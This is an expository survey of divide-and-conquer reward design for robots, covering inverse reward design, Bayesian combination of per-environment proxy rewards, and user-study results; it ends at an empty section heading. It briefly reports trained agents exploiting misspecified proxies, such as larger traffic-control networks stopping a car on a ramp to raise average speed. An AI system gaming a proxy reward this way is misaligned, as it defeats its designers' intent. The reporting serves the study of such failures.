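# Divide-and-Conquer Reward Design as a Defense Against Reward Misspecification

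## The problem of writing one reward for many environments

Divide-and-conquer reward design is a method for specifying what a robot should do. A reward function assigns a number to each possible behavior, and the robot looks for the behavior with the highest number. Usually a designer writes one reward function and adjusts it until the robot behaves well in every practice setting. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) proposed having the designer write a separate reward function for each setting, then using Bayesian inference to estimate from them the single reward function the designer intended. They call the method independent reward design.

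Their robotic example is a household arm with seven joints that moves through a room containing a table, a vase and a person. One particular arrangement of these is an environment. The sequence of positions and movements the arm goes through is a trajectory. The designer describes a trajectory by four features, or measured properties: how near the arm's hand comes to the person's head, to the person's torso and to the vase, and how far it stays from the table. Each feature has a weight, which fixes how much it counts, and the reward is the weighted sum:

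R(ξ; θ) = θ₁φ₁(ξ) + θ₂φ₂(ξ) + θ₃φ₃(ξ) + θ₄φ₄(ξ)

Here ξ is the trajectory, the φs are its features and the θs are the weights. A planning program searches for the trajectory with the highest sum. The designer sets the weights with four sliders, runs a simulation and looks at the resulting motion.

The designer can easily describe the desired behavior in words. The arm should keep clear of objects, stay farther from fragile ones, and keep a comfortable distance from the person, especially the head. The true reward is the reward function that would express these wishes correctly in every environment. The designer knows it only implicitly, and can recognize a good motion but cannot name the four numbers behind it. The numbers the designer actually sets make up the proxy reward.

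The usual practice, joint reward design, is to tune a single proxy until it works in all the training environments at once. Designers tend to undo earlier fixes this way, because a change "corrects the behavior in one environment, but breaks it in another", as Ratner and colleagues put it. The use of weighted sums helps explain why. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) point out that only the direction of the weight vector matters, since doubling every weight leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged. Raising one weight therefore reduces the influence of all the others. Suppose the arm brushes past the vase in one room, so the designer raises the penalty for approaching the vase. In another room the vase stands beside a seated person, and the stronger penalty now pushes the hand toward the person's face. The designer then raises the penalty for approaching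 the head, which makes the vase penalty relatively weak again in the first room.

An experiment with a much simpler task shows how strongly a reward can depend on its environment. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial to collect reward, to write a reward for a small grid world. The program has to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. Food lies in one corner and water in another, and the program can eat only when it is not thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed with thirsty or not. When food and water lay in adjacent corners, 83% of the participants' rewards led to the right behavior, compared with 47% when they lay in opposite corners. One participant gave 0.5 per step for being hungry but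 not thirsty, and 1.0 for being neither. Under this reward, the program earned more by fetching food when the walk between the corners was short, but when the walk was long, the best policy was to stay hungry and keep collecting the 0.5. Participants saw a randomly drawn layout each time they trained a program, never all the layouts side by side, so the experiment does not compare joint tuning with an alternative. It does show that people trained in reinforcement learning often write rewards that work in some environments and fail in others, even when they have only four numbers to choose.

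### Three kinds of misspecification

Reward misspecification is a difference between the proxy and the true reward that can make the robot behave in ways the designer did not want. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts these differences into three kinds and explains them with road traffic examples.

Misweighting gives the right considerations the wrong relative weights. A city that cares about both commute time and hard acceleration, which raises carbon emissions, might penalize acceleration too lightly. Ontological misspecification uses the wrong concept, such as measuring congestion by low average speed when the city cares about long commutes. Scope misspecification measures the right thing over too narrow a domain. If the city monitors speed only on highways, congestion moves to the local streets. All three could occur with the household arm.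 The reward may give the vase too little weight relative to the head. Distance may be a poor measure of the person's comfort if fast movements frighten people even from afar. Because the features measure only the hand's position, the reward would not penalize the elbow for knocking over the vase.

Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained networks of increasing size on each, and five of the nine proxies led to a drop in true reward. In one traffic simulation, where cars join a highway from a ramp, the proxy rewarded high average speed instead of short commutes. Smaller networks learned to merge the car they controlled, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept the many cars on the highway moving fast and left the passengers on the ramp stuck. By their count, only one of the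 four misweightings lowered the true reward, compared with three of the four ontological errors and the single error of scope. Nine proxies are too few to rank the kinds of error by danger, and a second misweighting, in the Atari game, also lowered the true reward when training ran longer. But a designer who gets the weights right has still avoided only one of the three kinds of error.

### Tuning by hand

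Despite these hazards, most people design rewards by trial and error. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and wrote to researchers about their methods. The researchers behind eight publications described how they had arrived at their reward, and all had followed much the same process. They defined a weighted sum, trained a driving program with it, and changed the weights or the features until the driving satisfied them. Knox and colleagues warn that a reward tuned this way may fit only the situations in which its designer tested it. They could compare a trip that ends in a crash halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space under nine of the published rewards, and seven gave the crash the higher score.

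Researchers, including those working on self-driving, often design rewards by trial and error. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 expert practitioners had used trial and error for their most recent reward. Language models now do some of this work. In some systems, a model writes the reward as code, trains a program with it, reads the results and revises the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study, compared six such systems and found diminishing returns from additional rounds of revision. According to the study, this is because most of the generated rewards are weighted sums too, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients.

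*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is for people to adjust reward weights. Eleven practitioners, all with advanced degrees, tuned the eight weights of Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which a craft has to touch down between two flags. They watched 15 pairs of video clips in which an expert had marked the better landing, and tried to find weights that agreed with the expert. Five practitioners, the control group, saw the total reward their current weights gave to each clip. The other six also saw an alignment score from −1 to 1, which summarized how well the weights reproduced the expert's choices. The researchers then trained landing programs on each person's final reward and counted how often the craft set at least one leg on the pad.

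The average success rate was 0.63 in the group with the alignment score and 0.20 in the control group (p = 0.042). Participants changed their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it. Suitable weights did exist, since the simulation's default reward led to success in every test landing. However, the sample is very small. The control group's standard error was also 0.20, which happens among five people when one person's reward succeeds nearly every time and the other four almost never do. One more participant with a successful reward would have doubled the group's average. The study also involved a single task, so it measures how hard it is to tune many weights but doesn't test the added difficulty of making them work in several environments.

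Reward weights are far easier to choose for some tasks. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), a study of simulated human arm movements, found that behavior hardly changed when the weight on distance to the target varied over three orders of magnitude, as long as the reward contained no penalty for effort. With such a penalty, too large a weight on effort made the arm fail the task, though a fairly wide range of weight combinations still worked. Tuning gets difficult when considerations conflict and few settings satisfy them all, and every additional environment can reduce the number of settings that work.

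### Inverse reward design

Divide-and-conquer takes its central idea from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which addresses a related problem where the designer has already finished tuning the reward. Alice, an engineer, has written a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The reward works in every environment she had in mind. Then the robot encounters lava, which Alice never considered, and her reward doesn't assign lava a sensible value. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive into it.

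Inverse reward design treats the written reward, or proxy, as evidence about what the designer, Alice, wanted, and infers the true reward from the proxy and its training environment. It assumes that the more Alice would truly approve of the behavior a reward produces in training, the more likely she was to write that reward. Her preference for dirt over grass is informative because a robot with the opposite preference would have taken visibly different routes. The training map had no lava, so a heavy penalty for lava, no penalty and a bonus would all have produced the same routes, and her leaving lava out of the reward is uninformative. The posterior, meaning the probabilities assigned to the candidate true rewards, is therefore narrow for dirt and grass and wide for lava.

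Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, with dirt and grass in much the same ratio. Robots that used the inference touched lava in a smaller share of runs than robots that followed the proxy literally. This also held in a version where two sensors gave matching readings for every training cell but conflicting readings for lava, which looked like the target on one sensor and like grass on the other. In a harder version, the robot had no feature for lava and received only 50 raw measurements per cell. The inference still helped, but every method did much worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, since it could mistake lava for the target before the reward was applied. The researchers generated the proxies themselves, without human designers, so Lavaland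 tests how the robot uses a flawed reward but doesn't show what flaws people actually produce.

A robot with a wide posterior still needs a planning method that accounts for the uncertainty to keep it out of the lava. The Lavaland experiments used risk-averse planning, in which the robot draws a set of candidate rewards from the posterior, scores each trajectory by its lowest reward under any candidate, and follows the trajectory with the highest score. Suppose a direct route loses 4 points for its length and crosses one lava cell, while a detour loses 6 and crosses none. Three equally likely candidates value the lava cell at −10, 0 and +10. The direct route then scores −14, −4 or +6, which averages to −4, and the detour scores −6 under every candidate. A robot that plans by the average takes the direct route, while a risk-averse robot compares the lowest scores, −14 and −6, and takes the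 detour.

The same calculation would make the robot go around an unfamiliar cell that held treasure, because the candidate rewards would differ just as much there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot also avoids good things, "like a giant pot of gold", and expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will solve this. Another, more technical weakness of worst-case planning is that its choices depend on which behavior counts as zero reward. The researchers had to compare several reference points before settling on the robot's average behavior in training.

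Later work faces the same trade-off. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train a program against the worst reward that still correlates with the proxy to a chosen degree, measured on the behavior of a trusted reference program. Assuming a lower correlation gives stronger protection but lets the program stray further from the proxy. The correlation doesn't limit the reward in situations the reference program never visits, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily bad, however good those situations really are.

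Inverse reward design doesn't save Alice any work, because it begins once she has a finished reward that performs well in training. It then makes the robot cautious where that reward is uninformative. For example, a self-driving car whose designer tuned its reward in clear weather would slow down on a wet road. Ratner and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on inverse reward design, applied the same inference earlier, while the designer is still adjusting the weights. They wanted to make the reward easier to write. The designer takes one room at a time, choosing weights that have to work only in that room, and leaves the inference to find a reward that fits all the rooms.

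## How separate rewards are combined into one

The designer writes one proxy reward for each of N training environments, but the robot needs a single reward that also works in environments the designer never saw. Averaging the weights is the simplest way to combine the proxies, but it fails. A small invented example shows why, and how the inference avoids the problem.

### Why averaging fails

Suppose a robot crosses a map made of grass, mud and water. A reward function sets a penalty per cell for each terrain, in that order, and a route's reward is minus its total penalty. In environment A, the robot can cross either two cells of grass or one of mud, and the designer wants it to take the grass. She writes the proxy reward (1, 3, 0), which gives the grass route a penalty of 2 and the mud route 3. She leaves the water penalty at zero because A has no water. In environment B, the robot can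 cross either two cells of mud or one of water, and she wants it to take the mud. She writes the proxy (0, 1, 3), which gives the mud route a penalty of 2 and the water route 3. Each proxy gives the intended route the higher reward in its own environment.

The average of the two is (0.5, 2, 1.5). With these penalties the robot still takes the grass in A, but in B the route through mud has a total penalty of 4 and the route through water 1.5, so it drives into the water. One cause is the zero that the designer left for water in A. The zero made no difference in A, which has no water, but averaging counts it as a judgment that water deserves no penalty. Leaving absent terrain out of the average doesn't fix this. Grass would keep its 1 from A, water would keep its 3 from B, and mud would get 2, the average of 3 and 1. The two routes in A would then tie, and in B the robot would still prefer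 the water.

The other cause is the arbitrary scale of each proxy. Multiplying a whole proxy by ten doesn't change the route the robot would take under it, but it does change the average. If the designer had written (0, 10, 30) in B, the plain average would have been (0.5, 6.5, 15), and the robot would have behaved correctly in both environments.

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, distinguish methods that combine the reward weights directly, ignoring the environment, from methods based on the behavior each reward produces. Independent reward design belongs to the second group. They note that adding weights is common in earlier work.

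### The designer model

Ratner and colleagues adapted their model of the designer from inverse reward design. It gives the probability that a designer with a certain true reward writes a certain proxy:

P(θ̃ | θ, M) ∝ exp(β R(ξ_θ̃; θ))

Here θ̃ is the proxy, θ is a candidate for the true reward, and M is the environment. When the robot optimizes the proxy in M, it follows the trajectory ξ_θ̃. The formula scores this trajectory by the candidate reward θ, so the numbers in the proxy affect the score only by determining where the robot goes.

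The parameter β measures how good the designer is at writing proxies. At β = 0 she is equally likely to write any proxy, regardless of what she wants, so the robot can learn nothing from her choice. As β grows, she becomes more likely to write proxies that produce the best behavior, and in the limit she writes only those. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give one justification for the exponential form. If we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best one on average, the exponential form is the distribution that assumes the least beyond this. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give β a more concrete meaning in one of their approximations, where the robot acts roughly as if it had watched β demonstrations of the behavior that the proxy produces.

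Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) report in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that researchers often leave β at 1 or set it by rule of thumb. They simulated people who taught a robot by demonstrating routes, comparing routes or stopping the robot. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low, because the robot then trusted mistaken feedback too much. To avoid this, they first calibrated β by giving the person four known rewards and collecting five pieces of feedback on each. They didn't test proxy rewards, but β could be calibrated the same way there by having a designer write proxies for a reward that the researchers already know.

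### Multiplying the evidence

To combine the proxies, Ratner and colleagues assume that each is independent of the others given the true reward. The designer writes each proxy by looking at one environment and considering what she wants, ignoring the other proxies and environments. The proxies still have similar effects because they are all based on the same true reward, but someone who already knew the true reward could not predict one proxy any better by seeing the others. A designer may violate this assumption if she starts each room with the sliders where she left them in the previous one.

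With independence, Bayes' rule takes a simple form:

P(θ | all proxies and environments) ∝ P(θ) × P(θ̃₁ | θ, M₁) × … × P(θ̃_N | θ, M_N)

P(θ) is the prior, the probability of the candidate before the designer has written anything. Each environment then contributes its likelihood as one factor. Jeon and colleagues point out that the same product can combine different kinds of evidence, such as proxies, demonstrations and comparisons, each with its own β. The robot can also multiply in the factors one at a time. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) does this when a designer adds environments one after another.

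In the terrain example, suppose there are only three candidates for the true costs, (1, 3, 9), (1, 3, 3) and (3, 3, 9), all equally likely at first, and let β be 1. To turn the designer model into a proper probability, the robot has to divide by the total over all the proxies she could have written. Assume that half of the possible proxies lead to each route. The likelihood of the proxy in A is then

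exp(−2·grass) / (½ exp(−2·grass) + ½ exp(−mud)) = 2 / (1 + exp(−(mud − 2·grass)))

where "grass" and "mud" are the candidate's costs. Apart from the factor of 2, which is the same for every candidate and cancels, this is the logistic function of mud − 2·grass. It is close to 1 if the candidate makes the designer's route much cheaper than the other, ½ if the routes tie, and close to 0 if her route is much dearer. In B the corresponding quantity is water − 2·mud.

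| Candidate (grass, mud, water) | mud − 2·grass | Likelihood in A | water − 2·mud | Likelihood in B | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 9) | 1 | 0.73 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| (1, 3, 3) | 1 | 0.73 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| (3, 3, 9) | −3 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.06 |

The last column shows the product of the two likelihoods, rescaled so that the values add up to 1. Only the first candidate agrees with the designer's choices in both environments, and it receives most of the probability.

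The logistic form is also used in training language models. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard model for reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people pick the better of two answers and β stands for how noisy their choices are overall.

Weighting the three candidates by their posterior probabilities gives average costs of 1.12 for grass, 3 for mud and 8.73 for water. With these costs, the robot takes the grass in A (2.23 against 3) and the mud in B (6 against 8.73). In a new environment where it has to choose between four cells of grass and one of water, it takes the grass, which costs 4.47 against 8.73. The designer never compared grass with water, but her two choices imply that water costs more than four cells of grass, because mud costs more than two cells of grass and water costs more than two of mud.

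This deduction is the limiting case of a very large β. As Jeon and colleagues explain, a choice by a perfectly rational person becomes a hard constraint, which rules out every reward under which another option would have been better. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use such constraints. Each piece of feedback leaves a set of possible rewards, and several pieces leave the intersection of those sets. Lazzati and Metelli assign no probabilities within the intersection, and choose the option whose worst loss under any remaining reward is smallest. Shi and Knox, also without a posterior, ask a person to compare pairs of invented trajectories, chosen so that each answer cuts the region of possible weights roughly in half. They can then report definite weights from the small region that is left.

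Hard constraints are simpler, but a single wrong answer can permanently rule out the true reward. With a finite β, contradicted candidates such as (3, 3, 9) in the table remain possible, at a low probability that depends on β. An estimate of β that is far too low can also do harm. At β = 3, the first candidate's probability exceeds 0.999. At β = 0.1, it is still the most probable candidate, but its probability is only 0.39, and the average cost of grass rises to 1.64. Two cells of grass then cost more than one of mud, so the robot takes the wrong route in A, even though the designer's proxy for A was right.

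### The cost of the normalizer

Most of the computing effort goes into the total by which the robot divides, the normalizer:

Z(θ) = ∫ exp(β R(ξ_θ̃; θ)) dθ̃

The normalizer is an integral over all the proxies the designer might have written, and it can't be left out because it differs from candidate to candidate. In the example, all three candidates put the cost of mud at 3, so the designer's route in B costs 6 under each of them. Without the normalizer, B would provide no evidence for choosing among them. The candidates (1, 3, 9) and (1, 3, 3) would each have a probability of almost 0.50, even though a designer with the costs (1, 3, 3) would have wanted the water. A candidate that set every cost to zero would be more probable than all three. Dividing by the normalizer corrects this, because a candidate then gains probability only if the designer's route was good compared with the routes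 that other proxies would have produced.

The calculation is hard for two reasons. The weights can take a continuous range of values, so there are infinitely many proxies, and for each of them the robot has to solve a planning problem to find the trajectory. Ratner and colleagues therefore estimate the integral by Monte Carlo, which means by random sampling. They draw a number of proxies, say K, plan the best trajectory for each, and take the average:

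Ẑ(θ) = (1/K) Σₖ exp(β R(ξ_θ̃ₖ; θ))

The method assumes that every weight lies in an interval of length 1. The space of possible proxies then has a volume of 1, so the average estimates the integral directly.

The trajectories in this sum depend on the sampled proxies and the environment but not on the candidate. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), which asks the designer to choose between small sets of rewards, therefore plans the trajectories for each proxy once, stores them, and scores them again for every candidate. With 1,000 sampled proxies and five environments, the robot would solve 5,000 planning problems in advance, and each candidate would then need only arithmetic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the estimate worked better when they added the candidate itself to the sampled proxies, but this requires some new planning for every candidate.

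The range from which the robot samples the proxies also affects the result. The example assumed that half of the possible proxies lead to each route. If all costs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, only a quarter of the proxies give mud more than twice the cost of grass, and only a quarter give water more than twice the cost of mud. The designer's choices are then stronger evidence, because a random proxy is less likely to produce those routes, and the probability of (1, 3, 9) rises from 0.90 to 0.95.

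### Sampling the posterior

The household arm has four weights that can vary continuously, so its possible rewards can't all be listed in a table as three candidates can. Ratner and colleagues instead use the Metropolis algorithm, a standard way to sample from a complicated distribution. It starts at some candidate, proposes another at random, and compares their posterior probabilities. If the new candidate is more probable, the algorithm moves there. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the new candidate's posterior probability divided by the current one's. In the terrain example, it would accept a proposed move from (1, 3, 9) to (3, 3, 9) about one time in fifteen. After many steps, the share of time spent at each candidate approximates the posterior.

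Because the algorithm uses only ratios, the total over all candidates that makes the posterior add up to 1 cancels out. The normalizers Z(θ) don't cancel, since each candidate has its own. Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay (2006) named such problems "doubly intractable" in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions*, because an exact answer would take infinitely many steps and each step requires an infeasible calculation. They warn that a walk using approximate normalizers doesn't settle on the correct distribution, which can cause problems in practice.

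Their own solution, the exchange algorithm, generates an imaginary data set for each proposed candidate so that the unknown normalizers cancel. In reward design, the imaginary data would be proxies written by a simulated designer with the proposed reward in mind. Drawing these exactly would also be difficult, and Ratner and colleagues used the simpler Monte Carlo estimate. *Exact and Approximate MCMC for Doubly-intractable Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2025) still starts from the same obstacle, that the standard algorithm's acceptance probability cannot be computed analytically for these models.

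He and Dragan replaced the Metropolis algorithm with a particle filter. The filter keeps a collection of candidates, weights each by how well it explains the newest proxy, and draws a new collection according to those weights. This method suits environments that arrive one by one, but it still relies on a sampled estimate of the normalizer.

### Planning with the posterior mean

In a new environment, the robot follows the trajectory with the highest expected reward, averaged over the posterior. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, this takes no more effort than planning with a single reward, because

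E[θ · φ(ξ)] = E[θ] · φ(ξ)

The robot can average the candidate rewards' weights once and use the result in its usual planner, as in the example with (1.12, 3, 8.73). Unlike the failed average of the proxies, this one combines complete candidate rewards and gives more influence to those that better explain the designer's choices in both environments.

Planning with the mean ignores any remaining uncertainty. A robot that is certain water costs 6 will always choose the same routes as one that considers 3 and 9 equally likely. Planning with the mean can also lead the robot to choose a route that is worse under the most probable candidate. Suppose the robot must choose between eight cells of grass and one of water. Under (1, 3, 9), which has a probability of 0.90, the grass costs 1 less than the water. It costs 15 more under (3, 3, 9) and 5 more under (1, 3, 3). These larger differences outweigh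 the smaller one despite their low probabilities. The average cost is 8.93 for the grass and 8.73 for the water, so the robot takes the water. This choice has the best expected reward given the posterior, but it is a mistake if the true costs are (1, 3, 9). Ratner and colleagues mention risk-averse planning as another way to use the posterior.

### What the robot can learn from a proxy

A proxy reward provides evidence only through the behavior it produces, so its weight on a feature absent from the environment carries no information, as with lava in Lavaland. After environment A alone, the candidates (1, 3, 9) and (1, 3, 3) each have a probability of 0.48, and (3, 3, 9) has a probability of 0.03. Only environment B, where water is an option, distinguishes the first two.

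To learn the weight of a feature, the robot needs an environment in which that weight changes the best behavior. The feature's presence alone is not enough. Mindermann and colleagues give the example of a flight-booking program. Its designer, Alice, dislikes overnight flights but forgets to penalize them, because the program never wrongly picks one in training. Her finished reward leads it to choose a nonstop flight for $7, which is what she wants. This choice doesn't show whether she would pay extra to avoid flying overnight, and in a later search the program books a cheaper overnight flight that she would have rejected.

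Theoretical work on inferring rewards from behavior supports the use of several environments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that behavior in a single fixed environment can't determine the reward behind it, but that a learner free to choose how actions lead from one state to another can recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible with a small number of experiments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines when the behavior of several experts who share a reward but act in different environments is enough to determine that reward up to a constant. Both papers study observed behavior rather than written rewards, but the same limits apply to the designer model because it reduces each proxy to the behavior it produces.

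Relying on behavior also has the advantage that the proxy and the true reward can use different features. Mindermann and colleagues asked simulated designers only about simple weighted sums but could infer a true reward with hundreds of terms for interactions between features. A designer could therefore set a few weights she understands while the robot infers a more complicated reward.

The remaining uncertainty matters more if the robot will work in a new environment. Krasheninnikov and colleagues observe that if the robot stays in the environment for which a reward was written, two rewards that produce the same behavior there are interchangeable. In a new environment they may lead to different behavior, so the posterior has to include the true reward itself, not just one that produces the same behavior in training.

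## What the user studies measured

Independent reward design saves work only if writing several proxies is easier than tuning one reward for all environments. The inference also needs proxies that mostly produce the right behavior. Ratner and colleagues tested this in two main studies, one on grid maps and one with a simulated robot arm. They ran three follow-up studies to find when the method helps most.

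### The two main studies

In the grid-world study, a robot crossed a map of colored cells, moving to any of the eight neighboring cells at each step. The colors stood for different terrains, and participants set the reward weights with sliders. The screen showed the desired path and the path the robot took under the current weights, and participants tried to make the two match. The researchers had computed the desired path from a true reward they chose themselves, so that they could score the results and give all participants the same goal.

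The study used five training maps, each with a different mix of terrains and none with every terrain. For independent design, participants saw the maps one at a time and wrote a reward for each. For joint design, they saw all five together and wrote a single reward. The 30 participants were US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each used both methods, starting with independent design.

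The second study used the household arm, a simulated Jaco. Sixty Mechanical Turk workers adjusted the four reward weights to match a target motion in each environment. Each worker again used both methods. People in a pilot had improved a great deal with practice, so this time the researchers varied which method came first.

The researchers timed the participants and then measured the regret of the resulting rewards, using 100 new, randomly generated maps for the grid world. Regret is the true reward lost by following the robot's trajectory instead of the best one. In the terrain example, suppose the true penalties are 1 for grass, 3 for mud and 9 for water. If the robot crosses the water in environment B, its penalty is 9 instead of the 6 it would have received for crossing the mud, so its regret is 3. Regret depends on how a misspecified reward changes the robot's route, so a reward with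 several wrong weights has zero regret on any map where it still leads to the best route. One slightly wrong weight can cause regret on many maps if the best route is only slightly better than another.

Participants also rated each method on six statements, such as whether it was easy, fast or frustrating and whether they had gone back and forth between slider values. In the grid-world study, the six answers were so consistent (Cronbach's alpha was 0.97 out of a maximum of 1) that the researchers averaged them into one ease-of-use rating from 1 to 7.

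Averaged over the two studies, independent design took 51.4% less time than joint design, led to 69.8% less regret, and received 84.6% higher ease ratings. The table gives the significance tests. All eight differences favor independent design. F compares the variation due to the design method with the remaining variation, and p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equivalent.

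| Measure | Grid world (30 people) | Robot arm (60 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Time | F = 4.61, p = 0.04 | F = 10.97, p < 0.01 |
| Regret, joint reward used as written | F = 10.32, p < 0.01 | F = 38.66, p < 0.0001 |
| Regret, joint reward treated as evidence | F = 15.33, p < 0.001 | F = 54.68, p < 0.0001 |
| Ease of use | F = 33.63, p < 0.0001 | F = 40.76, p < 0.0001 |

The time saved in the grid world is the weakest of these results. The tasks were also short. In Ratner and colleagues' charts, the average times are below 800 seconds in the grid world and below 600 seconds for the arm, so people saved a few minutes each on average.

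In the grid world study, the mean ease rating rose from 2.35 for joint design to 5.49 for independent design, an increase of 134%. The average increase across both studies was 84.6%, so the increase in the arm study must have been much smaller, about 36% if the two studies count equally.

The fixed order in the grid-world study probably worked against independent design, because participants had already practiced on each of the same five maps when they started on the joint reward. Ratner and colleagues think this may have put independent design at a slight disadvantage. Joint design always came last, so tiredness or boredom could have had the opposite effect, and the study can't separate that effect from the effect of practice. The arm study doesn't have this problem, and its results also favor independent design.

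### Separating the division of work from the inference

Unlike ordinary joint design, independent design divides the work and runs the designer's rewards through the inference. A joint reward normally goes straight to the robot. The inference alone could explain the lower regret, because many rewards may produce the right paths on five training maps while only some of them work on new ones.

Ratner and colleagues therefore added a second baseline that treated the joint reward as evidence too. They computed the posterior as if the participant had written the same proxy for each training environment, and the robot planned with the posterior mean. This lowered the regret of the joint rewards in the grid world, so the inference helps even when the designer hasn't divided the work. But independent design still had significantly lower regret in both studies. The gap in the grid world had narrowed,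 yet F rose from 10.32 to 15.33, which means the remaining difference was more consistent from person to person.

The designer model suggests a source for this remaining difference. It uses only the trajectories as evidence, so one reward that produced the target path on all five maps would give the same posterior as five separate proxies that each produced the target path on one map. Apart from sampling error in the computation, the two methods can therefore differ only when participants miss some targets. The lower regret for independent design implies that participants missed fewer targets, or missed them by less, when they worked on one map at a time.

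The inference can go badly wrong when a designer's reward doesn't produce the route she wants. Suppose the designer in the terrain example settles for the joint reward (0.5, 2, 1.5), which produces the right route in environment A but sends the robot through the water in B. The inference then treats the water route as the one she wanted. It gives the true costs (1, 3, 9) a probability of only 0.05, compared with 0.90 when both routes are right, and gives 0.95 to the candidate with a low water cost, (1, 3, 3). Ratner and colleagues don't report how often participants matched the target paths, which would have directly checked this explanation.

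### When dividing the work helps

The three follow-up studies all used the grid world. Each had 80 participants, 20 for each set of maps, and participants again did independent design first. On average, independent design took 25.7% less time than joint design and led to 43.6% less regret. The reduction in time was half as large as in the main studies, and the reduction in regret was a little over 60% as large.

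#### The size of the feasible reward set

The first follow-up varied how hard it was to find a reward that worked. Ratner and colleagues measured this by the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that produces the desired trajectory ξ in an environment M, within some tolerance ε:

F_ε(M, ξ) = {θ : d(ξ, ξ_θ) ≤ ε}

Here ξ_θ is the best trajectory under the weights θ, and d is the distance between two trajectories. In the grid world the tolerance was zero, so the paths had to match exactly. An independent proxy only has to lie in the feasible set of its own environment, while a joint reward has to lie in the intersection of all the feasible sets.

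In the terrain example, with costs between 0 and 1, a quarter of the possible rewards are feasible in A and a quarter in B, but only one in 48 is feasible in both. A designer guessing at random would need an average of four attempts in each environment, or eight in total, but 48 to find a joint reward. People don't guess at random, but they also have a much smaller share of feasible rewards to find when designing for both environments at once.

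The researchers sampled many groups of five maps and sorted them by the average size of the feasible sets and by the size of their intersection. They picked one group at random for each of the four combinations of large and small. Participants spent less time on a map when its feasible set was large (p < 0.0001). They also tended to finish a joint reward sooner when the intersection was large, but this trend could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). In an analysis of both methods together, a larger intersection was associated with less time (p < 0.01).

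Maps with small feasible sets took longer to solve but led to lower regret (p < 0.0001), because solving them gives the robot more information about the true reward. If only a few rewards produce the desired path, the true reward must be one of them, and the proxy is probably close to it. If half of all rewards produce the path, a correct proxy rules out only the other half. Regret was highest when the feasible sets and their intersection were both large, and lowest when both were small.

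Independent design reduced regret significantly when the feasible sets were large (p < 0.0001). With small feasible sets, the reduction was smaller and not significant. Ratner and colleagues conclude that the method works best when each environment is simple but a single reward that works in all of them is hard to find.

The inference may account for part of this pattern. Large feasible sets leave more room for a joint reward that produces every target path but still fails on new maps. The inference can reduce this problem without any division of work. The paper doesn't specify whether the robot in the follow-up studies used the joint rewards as written or treated them as evidence. Each combination of sizes also had only one set of maps, so other features of those maps could have affected the results.

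#### The share of features in each environment

The second follow-up varied how many of the five terrains appeared on each map, from two to five. Ratner and colleagues expected independent design to help in the middle of this range. With all five terrains on every map, the designer has to consider every weight each time, as in joint design. With only two, she sets a single trade-off on each map, and even a joint reward is easy to design.

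The results for time, regret and ease of use were largely consistent. The two methods performed about equally well with two or five terrains per map, and independent design tended to do better with three or four. The evidence was clearest for ease of use, where the advantage remained significant after a correction for the 28 possible comparisons among the groups (p < 0.0001 for three terrains, p < 0.02 for four). The differences in time and regret were significant only without this correction, in planned comparisons of the two methods at each number of terrains. This is weaker support, although correcting for 28 comparisons is strict when only a few of them bear on the hypothesis.

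#### The number of environments

In the last follow-up, the researchers removed maps from the original five or added new ones, so participants worked with three, five, seven or nine. They had no firm prediction, because more maps should make a joint reward harder to find but also require more separate proxies.

Across sets of three, five, seven and nine maps, independent design led to lower regret (p < 0.01) and higher ease ratings (p < 0.0001). The time saving was statistically significant only with five maps. With three, a joint reward may be so easy to find that dividing the work gains little. With seven or nine, the designer has to write a proxy for every map, whereas a nearly correct joint reward may already work on several of the additional ones. The main grid-world study used five maps, the only size with a significant time saving.

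In the conference abstract, Ratner and colleagues write that independent design "compares favorably" with joint design, whereas the preprint has "outperforms". The more cautious wording fits the follow-up studies better. Those studies support the claim that independent design lowers regret and is easier to use under many conditions, but the time saving depends more on which environments are chosen.

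### How far the results carry over to real design work

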